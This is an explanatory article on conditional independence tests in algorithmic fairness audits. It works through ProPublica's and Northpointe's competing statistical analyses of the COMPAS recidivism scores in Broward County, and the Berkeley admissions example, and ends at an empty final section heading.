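# Conditional independence tests in algorithmic fairness audits: the COMPAS recidivism dispute

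## What does a conditional independence test ask of a decision system?

Fairness auditors check whether a decision system treats people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. Simply comparing groups rarely settles this. If a bank turns down more applicants from one group, it may be discriminating, or it may be considering only income in a place where that group earns less. Auditors therefore compare people in similar circumstances, such as loan applicants of different races with the same income or employees of different sexes in the same job. These comparisons test for a statistical property called conditional independence.

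The central case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to offend again. Northpointe, a private company now called equivant, developed it (*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). According to ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, the software uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and Northpointe does not disclose the formula. Each score is a whole number from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives Northpointe's bands as low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. Race is not an input (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*,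 2017), but in 2016 ProPublica reported, from the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county, that the scores were biased against black defendants. Northpointe rejected the claim.

### Independence, overall and among similar people

Write A for the protected attribute and S for the score. The two are independent if knowing a person's group tells nothing about the score, so that every group has the same share of 1s, the same share of 2s and so on up to 10. In symbols:

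P(S | A) = P(S), or S ⊥ A for short.

Computer scientists call this statistical parity or demographic parity. The standard is hard to defend for a risk score, because a defendant with twelve prior offences should presumably score higher than one with none. If the length of criminal records differs between groups, the scores will differ too.

Now let X stand for covariates, the other recorded facts about a person that the auditor holds fixed, such as age and prior offences. A and S are conditionally independent given X if

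P(S | A, X) = P(S | X), or S ⊥ A | X.

The equation means that among people with the same X, knowing A gives no further information about S. For example, black and white 30-year-old defendants with two prior offences must have the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. The same must hold for 31-year-olds with two prior offences, and for every other combination of X values in the data.

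Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, use the example of a woman at a consulting firm who complains that the firm treats her worse than men in her position. She implicitly allows the firm to pay senior staff more than junior staff by comparing herself only with men in her position. Similarly, an auditor who adds a covariate to X allows the system to treat people differently when they differ on that covariate.

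The definition implies that if S is independent of A given X, so is anything computed from S alone, as Ritov and colleagues also note. ProPublica collapsed the ten scores into two classes and called those from 5 to 10 "higher risk". A racial gap in that label among people with the same X therefore shows that the full score violates conditional independence. The absence of a gap does not show that the full score satisfies it, because two groups can have equal shares above 4 while one of them has far more 10s.

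Software that does not take race as an input always passes the test if X contains every input, because the inputs then fully determine the score. Passing is uninformative in that case, since some inputs may be proxies for race, as a postal code can be in a segregated city. Ritov and colleagues call the requirement vacuous when X includes such proxies. Many weak proxies can together be as informative as one strong one. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a model with enough slightly informative features can in effect reconstruct the attribute that its designers removed. A test of COMPAS is therefore informative only when X includes fewer than all of Northpointe's 137 questions. If a racial gap remains, something outside X differs between the groups and affects the score, but this does not show that the software uses race as an input.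 The remaining questions are what that factor is and whether it belonged in X.

### A gap that appears and disappears

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard illustration of how much conditioning can change. In the autumn of 1973 the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, writing in *Science* in 1975, broke the figures down by department. Here sex is A, the admission decision takes the place of S, and the department is X. These are the six largest departments:

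| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

None of the rows above the bottom row shows a gap like its 15-point one. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) gave both sexes the same mix of departments by weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

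In five of the six departments, the differences between men's and women's admission rates are no bigger than chance would readily produce. In department A, women's admission rate is 20 points higher than men's, a difference nearly five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). Strictly, then, admission was not independent of sex given department, although the textbook lesson is that the gap vanishes within strata (the groups of people who share the same X). The difference in department A was also in the opposite direction from the one alleged in the complaint.

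Conversely, overall admission rates can be equal even when each department favours a different sex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two departments. One admits 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and the other admits 40 of the men and 60 of the women. The overall admission rate is 50% for each sex, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would find parity. Ritov and colleagues think such cancellation is rare in practice, but neither kind of independence logically implies the other.

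### Null hypotheses, p-values and the size of a gap

Even when a system is even-handed, real data never satisfy the equation exactly, because results in small groups vary by chance. To distinguish chance variation from a pattern, an auditor usually starts with a null hypothesis, here that S ⊥ A | X holds exactly in the population from which the data come. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far out of line with it as the observed data. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the system is fair.

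The test also does not measure how big a disparity is. An auditor should therefore report an effect size, such as a difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Wang's *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* works through an audit in which a system selects 12 of 40 people from one group (30%) and 80 of 200 from another (40%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 26 points to the smaller group's disadvantage to 6 points in its favour, and the p-value is about 0.21. These data fit a true gap of 20 points to the smaller group's disadvantage just as well as they fit no gap, since both lie 10 points from the estimate, so it would be misleading to report only "no significant disparity".

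With ten times as many people and the same two percentages, the p-value would drop below 0.001. That would be stronger evidence of a disparity of the same size. With 100,000 people in each group, even a one-point gap would be highly statistically significant, whether or not it mattered in practice.

So failing to reject does not prove fairness. The sample may be too small, as in Wang's example, or conditioning on the covariates may hide the unfairness. The chosen criterion may also not cover the kind of unfairness present, which is one reason why *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook, warns against treating a passed test as a certificate. Rejection does not identify the cause of a disparity, because the test uses only scores, groups and covariates, and a spiteful official can produce the same pattern as an inequality that arose long before the official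 saw the file.

### Logistic regression and the odds ratio

With six departments an auditor can compare rates row by row. With age, sex, prior offences and type of charge all in X, most combinations contain a handful of people or none. Kernel and resampling tests are one way round this. The more common tool is logistic regression, a model of a yes-or-no result such as the higher-risk label. If p is the probability of that label, the model is

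log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂X,

with A equal to 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. Within the model, conditional independence of the label and the group means β₁ = 0, so the test becomes a test of whether the estimated β₁ is too far from zero for chance to explain. Raising the number e to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds differ between two people who share the same X and belong to different groups.

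An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. *Multivariate Analysis and Adjustment*, a set of teaching slides, reports that Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men and 1,494 of 4,321 women. The men's odds of admission were 3,738 to 4,704, or 0.79, and the women's were 1,494 to 2,827, or 0.53. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5, but men were only 1.28 times as likely to be admitted. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare, and higher-risk labels are common.

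A single coefficient can also hide differences between strata. A logistic regression on the six departments, with department held fixed, gives women about 1.1 times men's odds of admission, with a p-value of roughly 0.2, which by the usual convention counts as no disparity. In department A, however, women had nearly three times men's odds. The model has one gender coefficient, β₁, for the whole university, so it averages department A with five departments where the gap was small. An auditor can add interaction terms to give each stratum its own coefficient, but must think to do so and must have enough people in each stratum to estimate it.

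### Three criteria, three independence claims

Equal treatment given X does not consider whether a prediction came true. The *Classification* chapter has an example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The hiring rates satisfy parity, but the carelessly chosen hires perform worse, and the company's choices give their group a bad record. To detect this, an auditor needs the outcome Y that the score is supposed to predict. For the recidivism score, Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes this outcome as "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". Auditors in Broward County measured it by whether the files recorded a new offence.

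With Y available, most of the argument over COMPAS comes down to three statements built from the same few letters.

**Conditional statistical parity** (S ⊥ A | X) requires the score S to be independent of group membership A given X, the covariates that the auditor accepts as legitimate grounds for the decision. It protects a defendant from being scored higher than people of another group who have the same relevant record.

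**Separation** (S ⊥ A | Y), also called equalized odds, requires that the score S not depend on group A among people with the same outcome Y. For a binary label, this means equal error rates across groups, including the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome who are labeled higher-risk. Separation protects people who will not reoffend from a greater risk of being wrongly labeled because of their group.

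**Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | S)** requires that, among people with the same score, the outcome rate does not depend on group. A judge who sees a score of 7 can then expect the same rate of new offences whether the defendant is black or white. For a binary label, sufficiency implies equal positive predictive value across groups, which is the share of people labelled higher risk for whom the outcome occurs.

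An auditor can test conditional statistical parity as soon as the scores come out, but must wait two years for Y to test separation and sufficiency. A score that flagged exactly the people who would reoffend would satisfy separation and sufficiency, because S and Y would be identical. It could still violate conditional statistical parity if, among people of the same age and record, one group reoffended more often. A violation of S ⊥ A | X therefore does not by itself show that a score makes errors. For scores that do make errors, separation and sufficiency generally cannot both hold when the base rate (the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs) differs between groups.

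Sufficiency is also easier to achieve than separation. According to *Classification*, standard machine learning tends to produce sufficiency without special effort, at least when the model can infer group membership from its inputs. A vendor who demonstrates sufficiency has shown a real property of the score, but often one that ordinary training for accuracy would have produced anyway.

### From pay studies to computer science

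Labour economists and sociologists ran tests of this kind long before anyone audited an algorithm. Brochier's *Comment évaluer la discrimination raciale et ethnique sur le marché du travail* traces the use of multiple regression since the 1960s in American research on racial discrimination in hiring, promotion and wages. The researcher regresses pay on schooling, experience and other recorded characteristics, adds race or sex, and treats any remaining gap as a sign of discrimination. Brochier finds the early work imprecise about method and important problems still unsolved after half a century. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, lecture notes for an economics course at MIT, raises the standard objection that a residual gap is consistent with discrimination but could also come from a characteristic the researcher did not record.

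Educational testing had a similar debate. In 1966 Anne Cleary proposed that a test such as the SAT is fair if group membership does not help a linear model predict later grades once the score is known, which is a linear version of sufficiency. By 1971 Richard Darlington had set out four fairness criteria in terms of correlations and argued that they conflict except in degenerate cases. The *Classification* chapter recounts this history and adds that machine-learning researchers had to rediscover it.

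In 2011 Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders moved from plain parity to parity conditional on an explanatory feature, such as income in a lending decision. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Zliobaite and Calders, 2013) distinguishes explainable from illegal discrimination. Their remedy, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe it, sorts people into strata by the legitimate factors, then changes decisions within each stratum until the groups have equal rates, keeping the stratum's overall rate the same.

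In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied the idea to criminal justice as conditional statistical parity. In their example, courts should detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. They compared this with fairness through blindness, which excludes protected attributes such as race from the inputs. They observed that blindness does not necessarily reduce racial disparities and that the remaining legitimate inputs usually correlate with race. They held that conditional statistical parity mitigates these limitations. It still allows overall detention rates to differ between groups if the groups differ in their numbers of prior convictions.

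In the same year, Ritov and colleagues showed that statistical parity, equalized odds and several other proposals are versions of one definition, x ⊥ a | z, with different variables held fixed. When x is the score, conditioning on nothing gives statistical parity, and conditioning on the outcome gives separation. Sufficiency has the same form, with the outcome as x and the score as z. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) uses statistical parity and its conditional version as the two core metrics for its legal analysis. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) described the quantification of conditional unfairness as still underexplored.

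ProPublica's reporters had little of this vocabulary in 2016. They used older tools, a logistic regression with controls and a count of errors by race.

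## What did ProPublica test, and what did it find?

ProPublica published its Broward analysis in the news article *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016 and released a note on its method the same day. Two findings became famous. Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, and among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. The first figure comes from a logistic regression and the second from a simple count. They bear on different independence claims, and the reporters computed them on different sets of people.

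### The people in each analysis

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. The reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They used jail and prison files to determine when each person had been in custody.

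*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* describes how ProPublica then narrowed its data. The reporters dropped the last 756 people in their numbering, for no clear reason, and another 670 because they could not find the case behind the score. Of the remaining 10,331, they kept anyone who had reoffended within two years and anyone who had spent at least two years out of custody. This rule left 7,214 people for the error counts, but it let in too many reoffenders, which distorts some statistics but not others. For the regression, ProPublica also needed the charge that had led to each score, so it kept only people with a case whose arrest or charge date fell within 30 days of the assessment. After this and a few smaller filters, 6,172 people remained.

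| Analysis | People | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, any offence | 6,172 | 3,175 | 2,103 |
| Error counts, any offence | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Regression, violent offence | 4,020 | 1,918 | 1,459 |
| Error counts, violent offence | 6,454 | 3,178 | 2,265 |
| Survival model, any offence | 10,314 | 5,147 | 3,569 |

The remaining people in each row are Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "other" in the sheriff's classification.

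### What counted as a new offence, and as higher risk

A 2009 Northpointe study had defined recidivism as an arrest that involved fingerprinting, a charge and a court filing. ProPublica took this to mean an offence that led to a jail booking and came after the crime for which the county had scored the person. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes committed before the assessment. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide. For violent offences it used the FBI's list: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The outcome Y therefore records what police and prosecutors did, so someone who committed a crime and escaped arrest counts as not having reoffended.

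The reporters counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide stated that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. The guide partly supports that cutoff, but Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook that recomputes the error tables, calls it arbitrary and points out that COMPAS does not predict whether anyone will reoffend. In a copy of the method note from the day after publication, ProPublica described the low band as 1 to 3, which it later corrected to 1 to 4. The counts are identical in both versions, so only the description was wrong.

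### The regression

In the regression sample 57.6% of black defendants and 33.1% of white defendants carried the higher-risk label, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a software library for fairness audits. To see how much of this gap other recorded facts could account for, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that explained the label by race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, charge degree (felony or misdemeanour) and whether the person reoffended within two years. These are the main coefficients:

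| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.477 | 0.069 | 1.61 |
| Hispanic | −0.428 | 0.128 | 0.65 |
| Female | 0.221 | 0.080 | 1.25 |
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 0.076 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 | 0.099 | 0.26 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.011 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 0.064 | 1.99 |
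| Constant | −1.526 | 0.079 | |

The race coefficient tests the claim S ⊥ A | X, Y, with S reduced to two classes. It compares black and white defendants who match on sex, age band, number of priors and charge degree (X), and on whether they went on to reoffend (Y). This claim differs from conditional statistical parity, which holds only X fixed, and from separation, which holds only Y fixed.

ProPublica's model used later reoffending to explain the COMPAS score, whereas a validation study would normally use the score to explain reoffending. Northpointe objected that this reverse regression was misspecified. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, from July 2016, that the model was never meant to predict who would reoffend. The reporters had found a link between race and a high score among people of similar age, sex and criminal history. They then added later reoffending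 to the model to see whether the gap would go away, and it remained.

Adding Y only partly answers an obvious defence of the software, that black defendants may have reoffended more often than white defendants of the same age and record. Y records what a person did, but a score produced beforehand can reflect only how likely they were to do it. Two people may both stay out of trouble for two years even though one was much more likely to offend, and holding Y fixed treats them as alike.

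The race coefficient is almost seven times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a tutorial that reruns the model from ProPublica's files, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.341 to 0.613. The form of the model raises more serious doubts. It uses one race coefficient for everybody, assumes that each additional prior raises the log-odds by the same amount, and puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same age band. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* notes that ProPublica also calculated ages as of April 2016, so some people were up to two years younger at their assessment than in the data. Age matters more to the label than race does in this model, so measuring age crudely is a concern, and later reanalyses have challenged the race coefficient on this ground.

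Among defendants with the same recorded facts, Hispanic defendants had lower odds of the label than white defendants, and women had higher odds than men. The result for women surprised ProPublica, since women reoffended less. A separate calculation in the method note suggests that the score overstated women's risk. Of the people whom COMPAS put in the high band, about 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

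### How 0.477 became "45 percent more likely"

The coefficient of 0.477 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.61. ProPublica wanted a ratio of probabilities, which readers understand more easily. Getting one from an odds ratio requires a starting probability, here called p₀, and the regression's constant supplies it:

p₀ = e^(−1.526) / (1 + e^(−1.526)) = 0.179

Converting p₀ to odds, multiplying by the odds ratio, turning the result back into a probability and dividing by p₀ gives

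ratio of probabilities = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 1.61 / (1 − 0.179 + 0.179 × 1.61) = 1.45.

That is the published 45%, and Berkeley D-Lab reproduces it as 1.4528. The arithmetic is right, but the constant applies only to people for whom every variable in the table is zero, meaning white men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later offence. Such a man has a 17.9% chance of a higher score, and a black man with the same record has a 25.9% chance. The same coefficients give different ratios for other people. All the profiles below are men with felony charges.

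| Profile | White | Black | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors, no new offence | 5.3% | 8.3% | 1.56 | 3.0 |
| 25 to 45, no priors, no new offence | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 | 8.1 |
| 25 to 45, three priors, no new offence | 32.8% | 44.0% | 1.34 | 11.2 |
| Under 25, no priors, no new offence | 44.6% | 56.4% | 1.27 | 11.9 |
| Under 25, three priors, new offence | 78.2% | 85.2% | 1.09 | 7.1 |

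The ratio of probabilities has to shrink as the starting chance rises, since no probability can exceed 100%. In the sample, 33.1% of white defendants had the label, and at that starting chance the odds ratio of 1.61 converts to a probability ratio of 1.34. "Black defendants were 34 percent more likely" would have been at least as fair a headline. But it would be wrong to conclude that ProPublica simply picked a favorable case, because the gap in percentage points is smaller at the reference profile than in the middle of the table. The odds ratio is the only one of these figures that the model holds constant across profiles, and it is the least misleading single summary of what the regression found.

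### Counting the errors

The error analysis is much simpler. ProPublica sorted the 7,214 people by risk label and outcome, first overall and then separately for each race, without adjusting for age, criminal record or anything else.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new offence, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New offence, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New offence, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
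| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of defendants with no new offence who carried the higher-risk label. It was 44.9% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was 28.0% for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 of 966). At this cut-off, the label fails separation by a wide margin on both rates.

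The result does not depend much on the reporters' choices. When they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, 16% of black and 5% of white defendants who did not reoffend were classed that way, a larger ratio than before. In the smaller regression sample, Responsibly calculates false positive rates of 42.3% for black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants. The two-year file includes too many reoffenders, but this cannot affect the false positive rate, which uses only people who did not reoffend.

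Separation does not condition on the covariates X, so the gap in false positives could reflect black defendants being younger or having longer records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested this with a regression on the non-reoffenders alone. Before adjustment, black defendants' odds of a higher score were 2.6 times those of white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, priors and charge degree, the odds ratio was 1.72. The recorded covariates therefore explain a good part of the gap but leave a substantial part unexplained, which agrees with ProPublica's own regression.

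The bottom row of the table concerns sufficiency. People with the label reoffended at similar rates in both groups, slightly higher for black defendants. ProPublica printed these rates in the method note but did not treat them as evidence of fairness. It relied instead on likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders who have the label by the share of non-reoffenders who have it. The ratio is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, so the label separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders rather better among white defendants than among black defendants.

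In its July reply, ProPublica wrongly concluded from these likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label changes the odds of reoffending, and the two groups had different odds to begin with. In the file, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

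### Violent offences

ProPublica repeated both analyses on COMPAS's separate score for the risk of violent crime. In the regression for this score, the race coefficient was 0.659, an odds ratio of 1.93. The constant was −2.243, which gives the reference person a 9.6% chance of a higher violence score. At that baseline, the odds ratio converts to a probability ratio of 1.77, which ProPublica published as "77 percent".

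This figure is even more sensitive to the choice of profile. The coefficient for defendants under 25 is 3.146, so a young white man with no priors and a felony charge already has a 71% chance of a higher violence score. A black man with the same profile has an 83% chance, which makes him 16% more likely to get one, not 77%. The model also uses less data, with 652 violent reoffenders among 4,020 people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* adds that the smaller of ProPublica's violent-offence files omits everyone whose new offence was non-violent, although they should be counted as people who did not reoffend violently.

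The error rates follow the same pattern as before. The false positive rate was 38.1% for black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 38.4% and 62.6%. Positive predictive values were low for both groups, at 21% and 17%. *Machine Bias* called the score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of the people with a higher violence score went on to commit a violent crime. But violent crime was rare in the data. About 11% of all defendants reoffended violently, compared with about 8% of those with low scores. People with higher scores were therefore about two and a half times as likely to reoffend violently as people with low scores, so the score was a weak predictor but clearly had some predictive value.

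### The survival model

A two-year yes-or-no outcome excludes anyone tracked for less than two years. To include them, ProPublica fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medicine for studying how long patients survive after treatment. The model compares hazards, which here are the rates at which people who have not yet reoffended do so at a given moment. ProPublica counted each defendant's time from the day of the score to the day of a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever came first, and left out any time in custody.

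The hazard for people in the high band was 3.5 times that for people in the low band, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own study. The model ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants correctly 63.6% of the time using the three bands and 66.4% of the time using all ten scores, while guessing would achieve 50%. This accuracy was nearly the same for white defendants (62.5%) and black defendants (62.3%).

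ProPublica then added race and interaction terms between race and band to test whether the score's relation to recidivism differed by race. Among white defendants, those in the high band had 3.61 times the hazard of those in the low band, and those in the medium band had 2.32 times. Among black defendants, the ratios were 2.99 and 1.95. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups, although the p-values for the interaction terms were 0.0574 and 0.0578, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The interaction was also not significant in the violent-offence model, where ProPublica reported no difference.

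Even taken at face value, these terms do not show that COMPAS overstated black defendants' risk. The model's race coefficient of 0.279 means that among people in the low band, black defendants reoffended at about 1.32 times the rate of white defendants. Combining it with the interaction terms gives about 1.11 in the medium band and 1.09 in the high band. ProPublica also reported in its method note that black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category. The ratio of the high band's reoffending rate to the low band's is smaller for black defendants largely because those with low scores reoffended more often than white defendants with low scores. On sufficiency, the survival model gives mild evidence that the score understated black defendants' risk, at least as police records measure reoffending.

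ProPublica's July reply reported that, after correcting for age, sex and prior crimes, black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. This result conditions on those factors as well as the score (Y ⊥ A | S, X), so it is compatible with the first result, but a judge who sees only the score does not have that correction.

### The article and the method note

*Machine Bias* reached a far larger audience than the method note, and in several places it made stronger claims. Its subtitle calls the software "biased against blacks". It says that criminal history and type of crime could not explain the disparity, because a statistical test had "isolated the effect of race". The regression did not isolate that effect, because it adjusted for only a handful of recorded facts, while the software also drew on questions about such things as the defendant's friends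 and whether a parent had been to prison. The method note supports an association: among people alike on those recorded facts, black defendants had about 1.6 times the odds of a higher score.

The article opens with two thefts, each of property worth about $80. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with juvenile misdemeanours on her record, scored 8 and was not charged again. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 and later broke into a warehouse. The gap in their records makes Prater's low score hard to defend. The pair illustrates racial bias less well, because the two also differ in age, and in ProPublica's regression the coefficient for being under 25 is nearly three times the coefficient for being black.

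Two statistics in the article are easy to misread. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. The article's table lists these figures as "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which many readers will take to mean the share of defendants labeled higher risk who did not reoffend. That share is lower for black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (41%). The article also reports that the tool "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time". The 61% is the positive predictive value for all defendants. When correct low scores are also counted, the label matched the outcome for 65% of defendants. The 61% is also further above chance than the article suggests, because 45% of all defendants reoffended, and so would about 45% of a group picked by coin flip.

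In August 2016 Jeff Larson, one of the article's four reporters, defended the work in a GitHub comment on a reanalysis by a user called abegong (2016). Larson wrote that the score over-predicted black defendants' risk and cited the 805 who had the label and did not reoffend. The totals give this claim some support if the label means "will reoffend", because more black defendants had the label (2,174) than reoffended (1,901), while fewer white defendants had it (854) than reoffended (966). They do not support the claim if the label means only "riskier than people with low scores". abegong asked whether ProPublica was alleging statistical bias or some other unfairness, and Larson suggested a closer look at the published articles. abegong reported having read each of them more than once and said that none defined "bias".

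## Why did the same data support the opposite conclusion?

Northpointe replied to *Machine Bias* in July 2016 with a paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They analysed the Broward data that ProPublica had gathered and concluded that COMPAS was not biased. Their central evidence, which ProPublica had already published, was that 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended. ProPublica had tested separation by comparing the labels given to black and white defendants with the same outcome, whereas Northpointe tested sufficiency by comparing the reoffending rates of black and white defendants with the same label.

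### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued that a judge sees a defendant's label without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend, so the useful figure is the share of people labelled higher risk who do not reoffend. In Broward, this was 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend who had been labelled higher risk, and nobody can identify the people who will not reoffend in advance. According to ProPublica, the company dismissed such error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

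Northpointe also compared how well the score ranks people within each race. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ProPublica objected that Northpointe had drawn smoothed curves, which suit continuous measurements and hide differences in a ten-point score. Even so, the AUCs for the two races are nearly equal. The corrections researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp calculated 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016).

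Equal AUCs are weak evidence of equal treatment, because each AUC depends only on the order of scores within one race. If Northpointe had added two points to every black defendant's score and let the scale run to 12, both AUCs would have stayed the same.

In its reply, Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates, arguing that an unbiased scoring rule produces unequal false positive rates when groups have different score distributions, and described ProPublica's logistic regression as a misspecified reverse regression. Both criticisms have substantial mathematical support, but neither settles whether the score was fair.

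### Recidivism regressed on score and race

Flores and colleagues took their method from educational and psychological testing, the field of Cleary's 1966 criterion. They kept the 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's regression sample and fitted

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ score + β₂ black + β₃ (score × black) + terms for age and sex,

where p is the probability of a new arrest within two years. If β₂ is not zero, black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at different rates. If β₃ is not zero, each extra point on the score adds a different amount of risk for each race.

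Without the score in the model, black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times those of white defendants of the same age and sex. Adding the score reduced the odds ratio for race to 1.09, and the interaction between race and score, added last, had an odds ratio of 0.99. Neither was statistically significant. Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of recidivism for both races.

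Adding race to Flores and colleagues' model raises its chi-square by 1.71 (p of about 0.19), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 for the odds ratio. The data therefore rule out a large departure from sufficiency but not a modest one. For violent offences, the race odds ratio was 1.24, which they also called insignificant, but adding race raises the chi-square by 5.15 (p of about 0.02). The violence score therefore passes the test only under a stricter significance threshold than the usual 0.05. Both estimates count against ProPublica's conclusion, since black defendants reoffended slightly more than white defendants with the same score.

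The model controls for age and sex as well as the score, so strictly it tests Y ⊥ A | S, X and not sufficiency. Without that adjustment, recidivism rates were 35% for black and 29% for white defendants with low COMPAS scores, 56% and 53% with medium scores, and 75% and 73% with high scores.

Some of Flores and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They argued that Northpointe had built the recidivism scale for people on probation and parole, not for people awaiting trial. This is a reasonable complaint about Broward County's use of the scores before trial, but that use is what ProPublica audited. They also objected to merging the medium and high bands, but when they treated only high scores as high risk, the ratio between the false positive rates grew, as it had in ProPublica's own check.

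### ProPublica's rejoinder

ProPublica stood by its findings and argued from the defendant's position. COMPAS labelled 59% of black defendants higher risk, but 51% reoffended. It labelled 35% of white defendants higher risk, but 39% reoffended. Mistakes about black defendants were therefore more often wrongly high labels, while mistakes about white defendants were more often wrongly low ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

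On base rates, ProPublica answered that it had adjusted for them in its regression and that its likelihood ratios do not depend on them. Bayes' rule in odds form corrects its mistaken inference from those ratios, that a white defendant with a higher score is likelier to reoffend than a black one:

odds of reoffending given the label = odds before seeing the label × likelihood ratio.

Before accounting for the label, the odds that a white defendant would reoffend were 966 to 1,488, or 0.649. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.23 gives odds of 1.45, a probability of 59%. For black defendants, the odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.059, and multiplying by their likelihood ratio of 1.61 gives 1.70, a probability of 63%.

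In their August exchange over the word "bias", abegong told Larson that he and Northpointe were "talking past each other".

### Both tests on the same counts

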